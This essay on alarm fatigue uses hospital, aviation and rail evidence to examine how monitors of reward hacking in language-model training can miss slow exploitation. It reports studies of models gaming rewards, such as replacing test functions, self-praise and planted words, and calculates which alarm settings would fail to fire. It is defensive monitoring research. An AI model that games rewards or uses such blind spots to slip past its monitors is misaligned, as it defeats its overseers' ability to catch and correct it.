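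For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 patients in 77 intensive care beds over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. But a single patient caused 45% of the reviewed alarms. That patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the leads, so the monitor missed beats that showed clearly in one other lead.

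Even when an alarm was correct, guidelines seldom recommended treatment. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the threshold for treatment.

### Slower responses and missing ones

Laboratory experiments show that false alarms reduce responses. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which participants were warned of an electric shock that was then cancelled. When warned again, they showed less fear on measures such as heart rate. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. Fernandes and colleagues cite a similar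 finding that nurses who believe 10% of alarms are true respond to about 10% of them.

If operators of training alarms behaved this way, retuning could help them catch more hacking. In the first worked example, 15% of alarms were real, and operators who responded to a random 15% of them would act on about 14% of hacking windows. Suppose retuning cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% and sensitivity from 90% to 70%. Then 41% of alarms are real, and operators who respond to a random 41% of them act on about 29% of hacking windows. With the false-positive rate at 1%, sensitivity could fall to about 45% before operators acted on fewer hacking windows than they did before retuning.

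This is a strong argument for retuning, but it applies only to hacks that the retuned alarm still detects. If operators lowered the false-positive rate by switching to a short rolling baseline, the alarm might go off hardly more often during slow exploitation than during healthy training, and extra attention wouldn't make up for that.

Researchers also distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm goes off, and reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), participants did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. The aid's misses mainly reduced reliance, but its false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. Lower reliance can be useful, because an operator who distrusts a silent alarm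 may look at the raw curves. Retuning could raise reliance again if it removes the false alarms and the operator never learns about the misses.

The most direct hospital evidence comes from a video study by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. The researchers filmed 210 hours of care by 36 nurses for 40 patients at a children's hospital. For potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared this time with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives their results in minutes.

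| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care, modelled time | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled time | Ward, observed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 8.3 |

In the modelled times, nurses took two to three times as long to respond after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. But the median time observed on the ward was lowest in the group with the most earlier alarms. A quarter of the alarms in that group still went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the group with the fewest earlier alarms. The high-exposure group had only 58 alarms to respond to, so a few patients could have had a large influence.

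The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' illnesses, and Bonafide, Lin and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with alarm fatigue. Paine and colleagues found just one other study that compared alarm load with response time. In that study, nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest. The study found no link between response time and the number of false alarms, so the nurses may have been slower because they had more work rather than because they distrusted the alarms.

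In an Iranian study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues recorded how often alarms got no response. They observed an intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after training its nurses. The percentages below come from the counts before the training.

| Type of alarm | Alarms | False | No response |
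|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 47 | 30% | 17% |
| Blood pressure | 91 | 56% | 20% |
| Heart tracing | 166 | 84% | 40% |
| Blood oxygen | 265 | 86% | 39% |
| Syringe pump | 13 | 92% | 15% |
| Breathing rate | 112 | 96% | 89% |

Apart from the syringe pumps, which produced only 13 alarms, staff tended to ignore the types of alarm that were most often false. This looks like the laboratory pattern, but urgency probably contributed too, because a ventilator alarm can mean that a patient has stopped getting air. After the training, false alarms fell by 54%, and the share of alarms that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from having fewer false alarms, because the training also taught nurses how to respond and there was no comparison group.

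### When a slow response is a good guess

A nurse who walks slowly to an alarm may be tired of alarms, or may have judged correctly that this one doesn't matter. *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, a larger study by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, partly supports the second explanation. It covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which the researchers judged 50 critical, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4 minutes. Nurses also responded faster when an earlier alarm had needed intervention, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. None of the delays endangered a patient, and Bonafide told HealthDay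 that the nurses did "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important".

But good judgment doesn't explain why response time rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which would roughly triple it over eight hours if the increases compound. The alarms presumably didn't become less important as the shift went on. The researchers also suggested that years of exposure to unimportant alarms might matter more than exposure that day. If so, an operator could carry the habit of dismissing alarms from one training run to the next.

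Air traffic control is a clearer counterexample. Wickens, Rice and colleagues, in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), analysed 495 real warnings that two aircraft might come too close, of which 45% were false. Centres with more false warnings had more warnings that controllers didn't act on, but the study found no evidence that controllers ignored true ones or responded to them later. Controllers could see conflicts developing on their own displays and had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning appeared, so an unreliable alarm did little harm.

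Both groups could recognise serious cases because they knew more than that an alarm had sounded. A nurse can recognise a lethal rhythm by the type of alarm, and a controller can see two aircraft converging. An engineer who gets an alarm about slowly rising reward sees the same curve whether the model is learning or cheating, and has to read the outputs to tell which. Most such alarms are harmless, so an engineer who guesses that one is harmless will usually be right, but the guess may be no more accurate for the alarms that matter.

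### Who changes the settings, and what happens then

Bedside staff seem to change alarm thresholds less often than one might expect. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, analysed 6,571 alarms from 562 patients at a Helsinki hospital. Only 35 (1.9%) of the 1,873 alarms about a patient's condition had a threshold that differed from the preset one. In the Iranian unit, none of the 694 alarms before the training had settings adjusted for the patient. These figures probably understate how often staff relax thresholds, because both studies counted only alarms that went off. They would have missed any alarm that stayed silent after a nurse widened its limit.

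Some alarms clearly need new settings. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The patient set off 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms during a six-day stay. Nobody changed the limit, although raising it to 150 for this patient would have prevented most of those alarms.

Larger changes usually come when hospitals alter the default settings for everyone. For the surgical unit, Jämsä and colleagues considered lowering the blood-oxygen limit from 90% to 88%, the limit for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two standard readings) from 80 to 75 mmHg, and the heart-rate limit from 40 to 35 beats per minute. They also considered waiting a further 10 seconds before sounding each alarm. They estimated that these changes together would have cut blood-oxygen alarms by 55%, blood-pressure alarms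 by 72% and heart-rate alarms by 97%.

The researchers call these figures hypothetical maximums, because they can't tell from their data which patients would have got worse and which would have recovered. A patient whose blood oxygen fell to 89% and then rose may have recovered without help, or a nurse may have responded to the alarm and adjusted the oxygen supply. In the second case, the patient might have got worse with the lower limit. The study also cites a survey in which anaesthesiologists considered limits of 88%, 86 mmHg and 48 beats per minute reasonable. For blood pressure and heart rate, those limits are stricter than the hospital's existing ones.

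Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997) found this problem in a randomised trial, *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, which assigned 647 recovery room patients to a blood-oxygen alarm limit of either 90% or 85%. The lower limit reduced the number of alarms from 1,007 to 395. But the share of patients whose blood oxygen stayed at or below 90% for more than a minute rose from 11% to 20%, and the share who stayed at or below 85% for that long rose from 2% to 6%. The second increase is more worrying because both groups had an alarm at that level. Patients with the lower limit apparently reached it more often because no alarm had sounded at 90%.

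Lowering the limit also did little to separate false alarms from real ones. False alarms fell by roughly two thirds and true ones by nearly 60%, so the share of alarms that were false only dropped from about 33% with the 90% limit to 28% with the 85% limit. In a later study, *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms* (1998), the same researchers applied different settings to recorded data from 200 patients. Averaging the readings over 42 seconds removed about as many alarms as lowering the limit to 85%, but more of the alarms it removed were false. The researchers recommended averaging over about 40 seconds. This supports improving the measurement before raising a threshold, although recordings can't show how patients would have fared if nurses had received different alarms.

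A Munich hospital made the opposite change, setting stricter low-blood-pressure alarms without telling its anaesthetists. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* (Meidert, Hornung and colleagues, 2022) compared 4,222 surgical patients from before and after the change. The alarm threshold for mean blood pressure rose from 60 mmHg to 65 for continuous measurements and 70 for cuff measurements.

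The share of readings below 65 mmHg stayed about the same (6.05% before and 5.99% after). But the share of patients with at least one such reading fell from 80% to 74%, and the reduction was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, health, type of anaesthesia and number of readings. The improvement occurred only in patients with very few low readings, while operations with a very high share of them became slightly more common. An earlier warning may therefore help with brief, mild drops in pressure but not with the most difficult patients, whose anaesthetists probably already knew about the problem. The benefit is uncertain, because the groups came from different months and only one of the four main comparisons was significant.

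### Quieter hospitals with no reported harm

Some hospitals have removed most of their alarms and reported good results. *Novel approach to cardiac alarm management on telemetry units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes how a cardiac unit in Boston widened the default limits on its monitors and stopped using audible alarms that reset themselves when the reading returned to normal. According to Paine and colleagues, audible alarms fell by 89%. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that weekly alarms for fast or slow heart rates fell from 62,793 to 3,970. Emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest fell by half, and the hospital found no adverse events that it could connect to a missed cardiac alarm.

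Paine and colleagues describe two other encouraging programmes. A children's ward cut its alarms from 180 to 40 per patient per day and reported no missed cases of sudden deterioration. An adult ward began monitoring every patient's blood oxygen, with wide limits and delays that kept alarms to about four per patient per day. Emergency rescues there fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. The adult ward's result shows that an alarm that rarely sounds can be much better than no alarm, but leaves open whether wide limits are as safe as narrow ones.

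These programmes are good evidence that hospitals can remove many alarms without causing a disaster, but weaker evidence that the changes did no harm, because serious events are rare. If a unit expected six emergencies during a study and the new settings raised the true rate by 50%, to nine, researchers would have only about a 29% chance of finding a statistically significant increase at the 5% level, even if they knew the original rate exactly. Whalen and colleagues observed a fall, which is reassuring, but they compared one unit before and after a programme, and other improvements could have contributed.

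Counting emergencies would especially miss slow deterioration. A patient who declines over several hours may need longer treatment without having a cardiac arrest, and a reviewer may not connect the decline with an alarm that stayed silent. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman found harm because they measured blood oxygen in both groups, whether or not an alarm went off. If they had counted only deaths and emergencies, the lower limit might well have looked safe. Similarly, a training team that reports no incidents after retuning hasn't ruled out slow reward hacking unless it also examined outputs that triggered no alarm.

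Unlike training alarms, the hospital alarms in these studies have fixed limits, so a patient whose blood oxygen keeps falling will eventually reach the 85% limit. The studies show the harm that can result from a later alarm, but they can't show what happens when the baseline shifts with the patient's readings.

### How harmless anomalies become acceptable

People can also change what they consider abnormal without touching an alarm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers first found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The shuttle had returned safely, and their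 analysis indicated that the joint would still seal, so they accepted the damage as a known risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they analysed it again and widened the range they considered acceptable.

In Vaughan's account, the engineers investigated each anomaly, followed NASA's procedures and made decisions that seemed reasonable given the previous ones. The warnings were hard to interpret because a damaged flight was often followed by undamaged ones, each piece of evidence was weak on its own, and damage eventually became routine. This resembles a rolling baseline, since the engineers increasingly judged new damage against earlier damage instead of against the original design. A series of steps that each looked small added up to a large departure from that design.

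The presidential commission that investigated the accident found a related error. The night before the unusually cold launch, engineers and managers discussed whether low temperatures made O-ring damage more likely, but they compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear relationship with temperature. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. A team that studies only the steps at which an alarm went off can miss a pattern in the same way.

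Vaughan's explanation is limited as evidence about alarms in general because she studied one decision that ended in disaster, and organisations accept many anomalies that never cause harm. The case shows how a series of reasonable decisions can lead to a bad one, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

In the Washington Metro collision of June 2009, the anomalies did come from an alarm system. A train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, and nine people died. The control system used electrical circuits in the track to locate trains. One circuit failed to detect the stopped train, so the system kept signaling the train behind it to proceed. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains Near Fort Totten Station* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board's report, found that the circuit had been failing to detect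 trains since workers replaced a component five days before the collision. Earlier trains had kept moving until the next circuit detected them, but the train that was hit had stopped entirely within the faulty section.

The control centre received so many alarms about circuits losing track of trains that controllers had come to treat them as routine. Often a circuit really had failed, but in nearly every case nothing happened. The Board concluded that managers gave faults in the train control system a low priority, which probably influenced how controllers and technicians responded. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro's engineers had developed a better test for such faults, but Metro had not made sure that staff used it throughout the system.

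### How far engineers resemble nurses and controllers

An engineer watching a training run probably gets far fewer alarms than a nurse. With independent, normally distributed readings, six alarms set at 3σ would produce about 80 false alarms in a run of 10,000 steps. The monitors in Drew and colleagues' study made more than twice as many sounds per bed in a single day. Exhaustion from noise is unlikely to be a major problem for engineers, unless a drifting metric sets off an alarm at nearly every step. The laboratory effects could still apply, because people in those experiments responded to how often an alarm was right as well as how often it went off.

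Checking an alarm is also harder for the engineer. A nurse can often see within seconds that a sensor has come loose, but the engineer may have to read dozens of outputs and decide whether the model solved the tasks properly, which makes it more tempting to assume the alarm is false. But an engineer can usually take an hour to decide without anyone being hurt, and can go back to the saved outputs later. A language model can do the first review without getting tired, though it may repeat the same mistake every time.

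Engineers may be more likely than nurses to change alarm settings. At the children's hospital where Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed, a nurse needed a physician's order to change an alarm limit. Whoever runs the training with a tool such as rlwatch can change a threshold in a configuration file. Low rates of customisation in hospitals are therefore weak evidence that engineers leave their alarms alone, particularly since engineers told Shankar and colleagues about teams that silenced noisy alerts.

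The Metro case most closely resembles monitoring for reward hacking. If a judge flags attempts to cheat in a fifth of episodes and few of those attempts earn reward, most flags may be correct and still need no immediate action. Reviewers could start treating them as routine and miss when cheating begins to earn reward. Anthropic may have had a similar problem. It reports that reviewers dismissed flags about faulty training environments while the company was building environments too fast to vet them. As at Metro, the pressure came at least partly from how the organisation arranged the work, and a different threshold would not have removed it.

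## Does reward hacking emerge slowly enough for this to matter?

The hack in the earlier examples, which took 2,000 steps to spread to 20% of outputs, was hypothetical. In published experiments, most hacks went from rare to common within tens of steps, which is too fast to count as slow exploitation for most alarms. A few took hundreds of steps. Researchers have reasons to choose experiments in which hacks spread quickly, so slow hacks may be more common in practice than in published experiments.

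### Why a hack starts slowly

Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If one answer in a thousand contains a hack, each batch contains hardly any examples of it to reinforce, so the hack spreads slowly until it becomes more common.

Biologists describe this kind of growth with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to show how selection changes the average value of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. They treat a model's possible answers as a population, in which each training step makes some answers more probable and others less. If ω is the factor by which a step multiplies an answer's probability, then

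change in the average trait = Cov(ω, trait).

A trait therefore spreads if training reinforces the answers that have it, whatever the reason. The full equation has a second term for traits whose value can change while the answer stays the same, but that term is zero for a hack that is visible in the answer itself.

A hack is a yes-or-no trait. If p is the share of answers that contain it, a line of algebra that is not in the paper turns the equation into

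Δp = s · p(1 − p),

where s is the average ω of hacking answers minus the average ω of all other answers. If s stays constant, p follows an S-curve. Its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by about s at every step. For s = 0.05 and a hack that starts in 0.1% of answers, the curve looks like this.

| Share of answers with the hack | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 47 | 96 | 141 | 184 | 231 |

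The share of answers that use the hack rises by less than one percentage point in the first 47 steps and by 80 points between steps 96 and 184. With s = 0.01, it would reach half after about 690 steps instead of 141.

The equation can't predict a run in advance, because s can change at every step and someone has to measure it. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes that have already happened. They tested it on traits that the reward did not target, which they distinguish from reward hacking. In one experiment, a small model answered arithmetic questions after a user had suggested an answer, and only correct answers earned reward. When at least half the training suggestions were right, the model learned within 100 steps to follow almost every wrong suggestion. The equation accounted for the change to within 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. It should hold equally well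 for a hack, because it doesn't depend on why training reinforces a trait.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that models how patterns of reasoning spread in training, leaves it to experiments to determine whether s stays constant enough to produce an S-curve. Some data now exist from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The table's last column, which is not in the source, gives the average s that would explain each result.

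| Word | Share of stories at the start | Steps to reach 50% | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 0.06 |

A single value of s fits the two most common words, but the rare words spread more slowly than that value predicts. With 128 stories per step, a word with a share of 0.16% appears in only about one batch in five, so most steps have no example of it to reinforce. The starting shares are rough. All are multiples of 1 in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

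Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks can still emerge slowly. But for much of that time, an alarm has little to detect. In related runs with the word "silver", the share stayed near zero and then climbed to about half in roughly 20 steps.

### Six hacks in one environment

The most detailed measurements of how reward hacking grows come from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). They built CHERRL, a training environment with two AI judges. One judge gives each answer a clean score based on a list of criteria. The other checks only for a chosen feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has it. The model trains on the total, while the researchers can see how much of any increase comes from the bonus.

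Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and health questions from HealthBench. On each collection they tested bonuses for four features: particular words or phrases (lexical), friendly closing remarks (tone), praise for the model's own answer (self-praise) and a rigid layout (format). Six of the eight combinations produced hacking. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. They suggest that these features were so rare in those tasks that the model would have needed a longer run to find them.

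To decide when a gradual change began, the researchers tracked two signals, each smoothed over five steps. The first is the reward gap, which is the average total score minus the average clean score. A gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs earn the bonus. The second is the share of top-scoring outputs that contain the feature. They paired each of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four share thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, the candidate onset is the first step at which both signals have reached their thresholds. The most frequent candidate counts as the onset. The earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it, and a wide interval means that the hack emerged gradually.

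The last column below is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. It compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

| Hack | Onset | Interval | Width | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | Step 68 | 68–79 | 11 steps | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | Step 91 | 91–95 | 4 steps | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | Step 116 | 115–161 | 46 steps | 1.09 |
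| VerInstruct, format | Step 301 | 301–443 | 142 steps | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | Step 460 | 460–466 | 6 steps | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | Step 478 | 478–492 | 14 steps | 0.53 |

The two self-praise hacks appeared last but spread quickly once they did. On HealthBench, self-praise passed every pair of thresholds within 6 steps, which implies an s of at least 0.08. If s had been that high from the beginning, the hack would have to have started in far fewer than one in a trillion answers to take 460 steps. But the researchers saw enough self-praise in the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio. Training must therefore have favoured self-praise very little at first, or even discouraged it, perhaps because it was more typical of poor answers. Wang and colleagues also attribute late onsets to a feature's weak association with good answers, although six runs is a small sample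 for establishing a pattern.

After onset, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40% (presumably percentage points) within 100 steps in every run except the format run on VerInstruct. In the HealthBench lexical run, the share reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The log-odds rose by 0.098 per step in the first interval and 0.101 in the second, which almost exactly matches an S-curve with s = 0.1. With a smaller bonus of 0.3, however, s fell from about 0.08 to 0.05 as the same hack spread.

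The format hack spread far more slowly. Its share reached 20% at step 171, 25% at step 224 and 30% at step 311, so it took 140 steps to gain 10 percentage points. Its s averaged about 0.004 and declined as the hack spread. The researchers smoothed the format figures more heavily, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but that can't explain a 25-fold difference.

The likely reason is that the layout is hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the words and phrases every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the layout only 66% of the time. A larger bonus didn't speed up the format hack, which took between 140 and 143 steps to go from 20% to 30% with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The size of the bonus had a clearer effect on when hacking began. In the HealthBench lexical setting, hacking began at step 133 with the smallest bonus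 and step 70 with the largest.

The VerInstruct lexical run is an intermediate case. Some outputs already contained the rewarded words before the model began to exploit them, so different thresholds put the start of hacking at different points in the run. An operator would face the same difficulty with any hack that resembles normal behaviour.

### What a rolling alarm would have caught

The earlier calculations show how a rolling alarm would have responded to the fast lexical hack and the slow format hack. Suppose an operator monitors the share of outputs with the feature, compares each reading with the previous 100 steps, and sets the threshold at 3σ. Suppose also that σ is 2 percentage points, which is about the sampling noise from 500 outputs when the true share is between 20% and 30%.

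The format hack rose by 0.07 points (0.036σ) per step, which gives an expected z-score of about 1.25 against the rolling baseline. Noise would push about 0.6% of readings over the threshold, so the operator would expect roughly one alert in the 140 steps and have about a 40% chance of getting none. If the baseline had been frozen when the share was 20%, the alarm would have gone off after about 40 steps on average.

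Mean reward would have been even less informative. If another 10% of outputs earn a bonus of 0.5, the mean rises by only 0.05. By default, rlwatch's drift alarm requires a rise twice that large, so it would not fire even if noise never interrupted the rise.

Suppose the lexical hack's share of outputs followed the S-curve with s = 0.1 and the alarm already had 100 earlier readings (slightly more than it would have had in the actual run). The expected z-score would rise above 3 when the share reached about 9% and stay there for about 34 steps, peaking at about 4. An alarm set at 3σ would therefore very probably catch this hack early.

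Common ways of retuning could hide even this fast hack. At this rate of growth, the expected z-score stays below 4.8 even without noise, so an alarm set at 5σ would probably not fire. A rule that requires 50 abnormal readings in a row would also miss the hack, just as it would miss a steady rise.

### Evidence for sudden emergence

Reward hacking can also emerge quickly in coding experiments. The LeetCode environment used in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* lets a model replace the function that tests its code. Without a monitor, Qwen3-4B began exploiting this loophole within about 80 to 100 steps.

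In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on LeetCode problems, most of them with the same kind of loophole. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs contain hacking, a much later point than in CHERRL. A higher hacking rate before training did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. Even with the same settings, the median onset of five runs differed on average by 24% from that of five others, so an operator can't assume that a hack will appear at the same step as in an earlier run.

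Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks the log-odds of hacking on each problem. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11% on average, even for a larger model than the one it had learned from. This gives some support to the log-odds model of growth, although the simulator lets the pressure towards hacking vary with each batch. They focus on when hacking becomes dominant and say little about how long the rise takes.

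One of its results suggests that growth per step depends strongly on the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. For the recipe with a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, both the simulator and the prediction from real runs had an error of exactly zero. The researchers record the final step as the onset when hacking never reaches 50%, so hacking probably did not become dominant in those runs.

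A company that trains a large model with a lower learning rate could see reward hacking grow more slowly than these experiments suggest. Smaller adjustments multiply each answer's probability by a factor closer to 1, so s should shrink roughly in proportion. If a lower learning rate made the fast lexical hack spread at a tenth of its speed, its share would double about every 70 steps while it was still rare. The expected z-score on the 100-step rolling alarm would then never exceed about 2.1, so the same loophole would produce slow exploitation.

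What a model learned before reinforcement learning also affects how reward hacking emerges. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models number puzzles along with the code that checked the answers, which the models could alter. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack. It then trained the other six on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hardly hacked at first, but began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps and reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90%. The Qwen3 models took longer to reach their peak. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all.

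Khalifa and colleagues also tested three small models, varying the percentage of 2,000 examples that contained hacks. Hacking rose later at 5% than at 10% or 20%. One of the models reached about the same level of hacking, 80% of answers, in all three cases, and only the speed differed. An S-curve would produce this pattern if the examples changed how often the model hacked at the start.

Older evidence for sudden change comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-sugar control and in an Atari game. With four of these rewards, real performance dropped sharply once the model exceeded a certain size, which the researchers called a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, small models learned to merge cars smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones raised the average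 speed by stopping the merging cars altogether.

These phase transitions occurred between separately trained models of different sizes, not during a single training run. Only one experiment, on an Atari game, varied the length of training. Real performance in that game at first improved along with the reward and later declined, and Pan and colleagues do not list a phase transition for it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how quickly a hack spreads from step to step. It is more relevant to an operator who takes a frozen baseline from an earlier run with a smaller model, because the larger model may behave in ways the smaller one never did.

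### Which hacks are slow, and how common they are

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In a sample run, the gap between scores on the flawed tests and scores on secure tests grew about a fifth as fast as the reward.

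EleutherAI says that many of the apparent hacks in that curve were honest solutions with bugs, which the flawed tests also accepted. A slow rise in such a gap may therefore mean only that the model is making more of the mistakes that the tests don't catch. A later section covers EleutherAI's attempt to estimate how likely exploits are while they are still rare.

After these results, the group switched to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which had been quicker to apply learned hacks to new problems. This was a sensible choice for studying hacking, but it shows how slow hacks get left out of the literature. Researchers need a hack that appears before their budget runs out. Prime Intellect's runs lasted 100 steps, the LeetCode runs with Qwen3-4B lasted 200, and those in *SimHack* averaged 232. A hack that took 2,000 steps to emerge would not have appeared in any of them.

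Only one of the six hacks in CHERRL grew gradually, taking 142 steps to pass all the thresholds. Another took 46 steps, and the other four took at most 14. Two more settings produced no hacking, and nobody knows whether it would have appeared suddenly or gradually in a longer run. We can't use these results to estimate how often hacking grows gradually in training at AI companies, because the researchers chose the features and tested only one small model.

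The experiments are more useful for showing what makes a hack slow. The format hack suggests that a hack grows gradually when it is hard to carry out, because the model has to learn a skill as well as a habit. Competition from the real task also slows a hack. In Prime Intellect's experiments with the word "silver", the hack reached half of the outputs in 38 steps when the real task was nearly impossible, and in 77 when the model could still improve at it steadily. An exploit that is rare but easy tends to appear late and then spread fast, as did the word "silver" and, in CHERRL, self-praise.

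Several fast hacks could also add up to one slow rise. If the lexical hack from CHERRL worked on only 5% of tasks, it would add 5 percentage points to the overall share of hacked outputs. With sampling noise of 0.7 points, the expected z-score on the rolling alarm would peak at about 2.5. Noise would still set off about four scattered alerts at a 3σ threshold, but usually none at 4σ. Four such hacks on different tasks, starting 500 steps apart, would bring the overall share to 20% in 2,000 steps, as in the hypothetical example. CHERRL and *SimHack* could not have produced this pattern, because each of their runs had a single planted flaw. EleutherAI used 26 kinds of problem, but the Qwen models learned too little hacking to show whether this pattern occurs.

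## Has slow exploitation slipped past monitoring at AI companies?

Rewarded habits and cheating have grown in training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody stopped them in time. But no public account seems to describe an operator missing a hack because they had made an alarm less sensitive. Several published cases include an early signal that looked harmless and a later hack that was missed, but none includes a change to the alarm in between.

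### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the models behind ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage this style, but the reward also tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI later compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words, and found this tendency in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

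Nobody knew about the tendency in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI writes that the prevalence of goblins "did not look especially alarming" at the time. This was reasonable, because a rare word that becomes 2.75 times as common can still be rare, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer does no harm.

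A few months later, employees and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which led investigators to the reward. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

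The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Reusing the models' answers as training examples may have spread the habit further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate during supervised fine-tuning.

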